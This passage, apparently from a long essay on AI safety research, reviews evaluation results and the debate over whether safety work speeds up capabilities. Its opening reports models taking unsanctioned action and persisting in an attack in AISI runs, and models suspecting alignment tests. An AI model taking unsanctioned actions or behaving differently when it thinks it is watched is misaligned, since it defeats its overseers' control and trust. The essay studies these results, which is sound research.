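| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored perfectly, but for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be too difficult, so a more skilled model with the same inclinations might have attacked. Attack rates did rise with capability from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra and from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5.

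The later Claude models did much better, which might show that retraining can restore good conduct. But they also raised the possibility that they were in an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of samples. The researchers therefore can't say how much of the improvement is due to better alignment. Astra's result is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of runs it said that its tool results were fabricated.

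### Failures that serve no goal

Hägele and colleagues' *Hot Mess* study suggests that models may be less likely to pursue a wrong goal competently than to fail inconsistently. As models reasoned for longer, a larger share of their error came from variance (errors that change from run to run) rather than bias (errors that repeat).

Hägele and colleagues also tested models in a way that bears on the argument that the world corrects mistakes but not goals. They trained models of various sizes to imitate, one step at a time, a program that finds the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the models grew, bias fell much faster than variance. The larger models learned to aim for the lowest point sooner than they learned to reach it consistently, which is the opposite of what Yudkowsky and Soares would expect.

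But every training example showed a program pursuing the correct goal, and the test didn't distinguish that goal from a proxy. It was like testing the CoinRun agent with the coin still at the end of the level. The experiment shows that a model can learn an aim before it learns to pursue it reliably, but not whether the model would keep that aim if conditions changed.

The researchers suggest two reasons to expect incoherence. A model that generates text or actions step by step has no built-in tendency to steer towards a goal, so training has to create that tendency. Small deviations also build up over a long task unless something corrects them.

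Averaging over repeated attempts is one way to correct errors that come from variance. Suppose a model's squared bias is 0.04 and its variance is 0.12, so variance makes up 75% of its error. Averaging four independent attempts divides the variance by four, to 0.03, and reduces the total error from 0.16 to 0.07. Averaging doesn't change the bias, so the total error can't fall below 0.04. Hägele and colleagues confirmed this pattern with o4-mini on science questions.

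An agent at work often can't reduce its errors by averaging several attempts, because some actions, such as deleting a database, can't be undone. It has to catch a bad step before taking it. Calibration, good self-prediction and the ability to recognise high-impact actions don't improve a system's aims, but they would matter more for safety if most serious failures turn out to be incoherent.

Hägele and colleagues also say that their findings make some alignment research more important. They split bias into two parts:

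bias = departure from the training objective + error in the training objective

The researchers expect variance and the first part of bias to shrink as models improve. Greater capability does not reduce the second part, so if developers reward the wrong thing, the resulting error could come to dominate. The researchers believe their own tasks had no serious errors of this kind. The study therefore provides little evidence about the case that worries people most, in which a capable system has learned a wrong goal from a faulty reward.

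The measure can also give opposite results for the same episode. If a run scores 1 when the model takes unsanctioned action and 0 when it doesn't, and the target is 0, then incoherence equals the share of runs in which the model behaves properly, as with the coding tests. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in nine of AISI's 43 runs, so its incoherence was 79%, which makes the behaviour look like an occasional accident. In the replays with 16 additions, which began partway through the worst of those runs, it continued the attack every time, so its incoherence was zero. Whether a run went wrong seems to have depended partly on chance, but once this one had, the model pursued the attack consistently and with considerable skill.

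## Whether safety researchers should work on properties that are also capabilities

Suppose a safety researcher finds a way to make AI billing assistants much better at noticing their own mistakes. The assistants become safer to use, but the same method might help a developer build a more powerful system sooner. This side effect is called a capability externality, and researchers disagree about how much it should influence which projects they choose.

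Some people doubt that safety work and capabilities work can be separated. In a January 2023 interview, *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*, OpenAI's chief executive called capabilities and alignment "almost the same thing" and said that progress on each had helped the other. His description fits the safety benchmarks whose scores rise with capability, but not sycophancy, jailbreaks or blackmail.

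### Working on what scale won't fix

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) recommends that researchers improve the balance between safety and general capabilities. Raising a safety score by making the whole system more powerful may add as much risk as it removes.

Hendrycks has illustrated this with image classifiers. More accurate classifiers also tend to be better at anomaly detection, which means noticing inputs unlike those in training, so a researcher could improve anomaly detection just by building a more accurate classifier. But if the trend continued to perfect accuracy, the classifier would rank an unusual image as more anomalous than an ordinary one only about 88% of the time. Doing better requires a method that improves anomaly detection without relying on accuracy.

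Hendrycks and Mazeika also designed a questionnaire for researchers to attach to their papers. One question is whether general cognitive ability or education strongly predicts the ability under study. *Representation Engineering* (2023), which presents ways to read and adjust a model's internal activations, includes a completed copy. The paper argues that its methods only nudge the behaviour of a fixed model, so they don't broadly improve general capabilities.

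Ren, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues measured how strongly safety benchmarks correlate with capabilities. Based on the results, they advise safety researchers to leave properties that improve with scale to capability researchers, concentrate on those that don't, and report the capability correlation of every new safety benchmark. They don't trust informal rules, such as comparing safety methods only on the same model, to keep safety separate from capability. In research on corrupted images, early metrics controlled for capability, but later researchers gradually stopped using them.

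They also want training methods that make safety rise with capability. If every developer adopted a method that made larger models harder to attack, researchers could move on to other problems. This complicates the first piece of advice, because a funder who saw a high correlation might cut the safety training that produced it.

*The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* adds that the issue is urgent because safety researchers may get only a small share of the computing power if AI systems start to automate AI research. They shouldn't spend that share on goals that amount to making models smarter, but Ren and colleagues think the field often does this already. Work by a well-known safety team tends to count as safety research whatever its content, and applicants for safety grants have an incentive to describe capability work as safety work.

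Some funders try to screen out such work. One call for safety proposals excluded those that improve safety mainly by raising standard performance measures such as accuracy. A reader pointed out that this rule would still allow work that makes a model more aware of its situation, which would help a saboteur.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety* is for problems that arise when AI agents interact and that market forces won't solve. This filter differs from Ren and colleagues'. For example, calibration doesn't reliably improve with scale, but a company that loses customers over made-up facts has a reason to work on it. Customers are much less likely to pay for protection against a hidden flaw they have never noticed.

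### Does commercial value count against a project?

In early 2023, Christiano and Hendrycks argued about capability externalities on an online forum. Christiano thought that avoiding them would rule out too much useful work. Unreliable systems are hard to sell, so any research that makes real systems more robust also makes products more valuable. Research on honesty does too, because companies were holding back AI systems that confidently made false statements.

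Hendrycks answered by distinguishing commercial value from general capabilities, meaning abilities like prediction, reasoning and planning that help with almost everything. Training image classifiers to resist attacks usually lowers their accuracy on ordinary images, so it isn't capability research even if customers want it. In his view, if it ever became the best way to raise accuracy, capability researchers would quickly take it up and safety researchers should stop working on it. He similarly distinguished honesty from truthfulness, which also requires accuracy. He granted that safer products sell better and so could speed up AI development, but thought this effect was very small compared with that of working on capabilities directly.

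However, safety research can do harm by making a system more commercially valuable, even when its capability stays the same. *When is AI safety research harmful* gives the example of a house-cleaning robot that nobody could sell at a profit because it occasionally kills babies. Safety research that fixed this obvious failure might make the robot profitable to sell while it still had a rarer and more catastrophic one. A correlation with capabilities wouldn't reveal this harm.

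The two also disagreed about ChatGPT. Hendrycks said that an alignment team's work on InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, had hastened ChatGPT and drawn billions of dollars into AI. Christiano blamed the way OpenAI released ChatGPT, free to the public and with great publicity. Anthropic had trained a very similar assistant long before and used it for research without attracting attention, so a laboratory can do such research quietly. But the researcher who chooses the project may have little say over the release.

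### Putting a price on acceleration

Hendrycks judged projects by their ratio of safety to capability. A ratio always favours a project with no side effects, however little good it does. Christiano compared a project that produces one unit of safety and no capability with one that produces ten units of safety and one of capability, where every unit takes similar labour to produce. He preferred the second, and suggested subtracting the cost instead:

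net value = safety gained − X × capability gained

The first project is worth 1 and the second is worth 10 − X, so they tie when X is 9. If X is above 10, the second project does more harm than good.

*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), by the AI safety company Conjecture, argues that advancing capabilities does serious harm because small early gains compound, and because they add up if every safety researcher dismisses their own as negligible. Conjecture was mainly criticising people who advance capabilities on purpose and justify it as helping alignment, but parts of its argument also apply to capability gains that are a side effect of safety work.

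A commenter replied that compounding doesn't increase the time lost. Suppose capability doubles every year and a discovery immediately raises it by 10%. Every later milestone arrives about seven weeks early, whether the discovery came this year or a decade ago. The loss grows only if the discovery also speeds up later progress, for example by attracting investment. X should therefore be higher for work that excites investors.

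Another comment on *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* estimates the cost of side effects from three guesses:

- A is the share of AI researchers who work on safety, perhaps 1% to 10%.
- B is how much they speed up capabilities, compared with working on capabilities directly. The guess is 10%.
- C is how bad it is to speed up capabilities by a month, compared with how good it is to speed up safety research by a month. The guess is 10.

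Multiplying them gives the cost of the side effects as a share of the value of the safety work:

A × B × C = 0.01 to 0.1

So the side effects cancel 1% to 10% of the benefit. The commenter's estimate was closer to 1%, partly because better chips and experience with products also speed up AI. Avoiding 30% of possible safety topics would probably reduce the benefit by much more than 30%, since researchers would crowd into the remaining topics.

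These guesses also imply a rough value for X. If equal labour produces equal progress and safety researchers make up 1% of the field, the labour that advances safety research by a month would advance capability research by only 1% of a month. X is therefore about A × C, or between 0.1 and 1. For X to reach 9, advancing capability research by a month would have to do 90 to 900 times as much harm as advancing safety research by a month does good.

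The commenter expected most of the disagreement to be about B, which many people in AI safety seem to put near 100%, or even 1,000% for good alignment work. At 100% the side effects would cancel the benefit, and at 1,000% they would outweigh it tenfold. Figures this high make sense only if safety researchers have unusually valuable ideas. A participant in the exchange with Hendrycks thought they did, and cited Christiano's own early work on training models with human feedback.

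Christiano replied that most progress comes from spending more on larger models, and that clever ideas matter less than people think. If 10% of researchers worked on safety and ignored side effects, he expected overall progress to speed up by less than 1%, or at most about five weeks over ten years.

The harm from acceleration also depends on when it happens. Faster progress now may use up the easy discoveries and make later progress slower. In one commenter's example, the world loses a year now but gets half a year back later. If time close to the arrival of dangerous AI is twice as useful for safety work as time now, the loss and the gain cancel out. The same commenter still thought faster progress was probably harmful by 2023.

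All these figures are guesses, but they are a strong reason not to reject a project merely because it has some side effect. They are much less reassuring about a project whose main result is a better general reasoner, because B could then be close to 100% or higher.

### Judging research by its focus

The subtraction requires forecasting a project's effects, and Richard Ngo, who has worked on AI safety at DeepMind and OpenAI, thinks such forecasts are usually too hard to make. One of his examples is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce responses that people rate highly. RLHF made language models more obedient, but also better at carrying out tasks coherently. Methods for supervising advanced systems can also improve both safety and capabilities. In one study, AI critics found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated flawless,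 so the same critics could help produce better training data.

Researchers also disagree about which effects are good. Someone who thinks alignment is extremely difficult may consider most current safety research useless or harmful, while someone more optimistic may welcome the same work. In 2024, Ngo therefore proposed classifying research by its focus instead of its effects. He asks whether it concentrates on average performance or on rare, worst-case misbehaviour, and whether it aims to build something, to understand behaviour or to understand the cognition that produces behaviour. These are simplified versions of his examples:

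| | Average case | In between | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Building larger models | RLHF | Resisting attacks |
| Science of behaviour | Studying how training optimises models | Supervising systems more capable than people | Limiting what misaligned systems can do |
| Science of cognition | Finding concepts inside models | Tracing mechanisms inside models | Developing theories of agency |

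Ngo classifies work near the bottom right as alignment research and work near the top left as capability research. Most machine learning research is neither, because it improves performance only in narrow areas.

His focus on worst cases suits the example of the billing saboteur, whose few flaws would barely change an average. He compares this work to computer security, which companies tend to neglect unless it is a team's main job.

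He studies cognition because a system's behaviour doesn't reveal its motives. Schmidt Sciences' *The Science of Trustworthy AI*, a research agenda for 2026, also emphasises scientific understanding and compares the development of frontier AI to alchemy.

However, Ngo's classification still involves forecasting. It replaces a forecast about each project with a forecast that certain types of research will help, and he acknowledges that research on cognition can improve capabilities too. One of his examples is adjusting a model's activations to get more capable behaviour, which is close to what *Representation Engineering* does. The paper's questionnaire answer may be right about its own experiments and still wrong about what other people will do with the method.

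### Improving AI's judgement so it can help with alignment

Abram Demski, an alignment researcher who used to work at MIRI, argued in 2025 that safety researchers should sometimes work on capabilities deliberately. He was responding to John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, who thinks the most likely route to disaster is "slop", meaning AI output that looks good but is wrong. A laboratory might ask an AI how to align a much more powerful successor, get a convincing answer that doesn't work, and rely on it to build the successor. This could happen even if the first AI had no bad goals.

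Demski wants AI systems to have better judgement before laboratories rely on them for such advice. He wants the systems to apply what they know, including about human values, in every relevant context, to correct mistakes instead of rationalising them, and to recognise the limits of their knowledge. He had noticed that models' mathematical proofs were becoming more convincing faster than they were becoming correct. Models have improved greatly at proofs since then, and software can check a formal proof, but it can't check whether a safety plan will work on a system that doesn't exist yet.

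He imagines someone discovering a method that makes language models use their knowledge consistently. If the discoverer keeps it secret to avoid speeding up capabilities, a later model persuades people to adopt inadequate safety measures. If the discoverer publishes it, AI advances faster, but the later model assesses its own safety proposals realistically.

The strongest objection in the comments was that an AI that produces slop is just a weak AI. The commenter thought the main obstacle to dangerous superintelligence was AI's inability to understand complex subjects correctly, so removing slop would hasten the danger as much as it helped safety. Capability researchers will have to solve that problem anyway, and safety researchers could wait for them to do it. Publishing a solution early would only leave less time to prepare, unless something else would still delay superintelligence.

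The commenter also asked why an AI that produced bad safety ideas would produce good ideas for improving itself. Demski answered that developers can quickly test whether a change makes a model perform better, so they can discard the bad ideas. They can't as easily test the long-term effects, which are what matter for safety.

Another participant suggested that the right research might bring helpful abilities forward by three days for every day it brought dangerous ones forward. If speeding up capabilities by a month does ten times as much harm as speeding up safety research by a month does good, such research would still do more harm than good unless having the helpful abilities three days earlier sped up safety research by more than ten days. Demski doubted that weighing safety against capability on a single scale could settle the question, because he wanted to prevent a particular mistake.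 But he conceded that if laboratories would ignore their own AI's warnings, sharing almost any capability-relevant insight with them would be a bad idea.

Later evidence counts against treating all these improvements as one general ability. GPT-6.2 Astra's guessing and Claude Mythos 5's motivated reasoning suggest that models don't automatically learn to admit ignorance or resist rationalisation as they become more capable, so waiting for more capable models may not solve either problem. The objection is stronger against the method for using knowledge consistently, since that would help with almost any task.

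Some safety funding already goes to tools that could speed up research of any kind. The Foresight Institute, which plans to give about $5 million a year in AI safety grants, has asked for open-source agents that can read papers, form hypotheses and run experiments in different fields. A lab working on capabilities could use the same agents. They would also make Demski's problem worse if they produced convincing safety research faster than people could find its mistakes.
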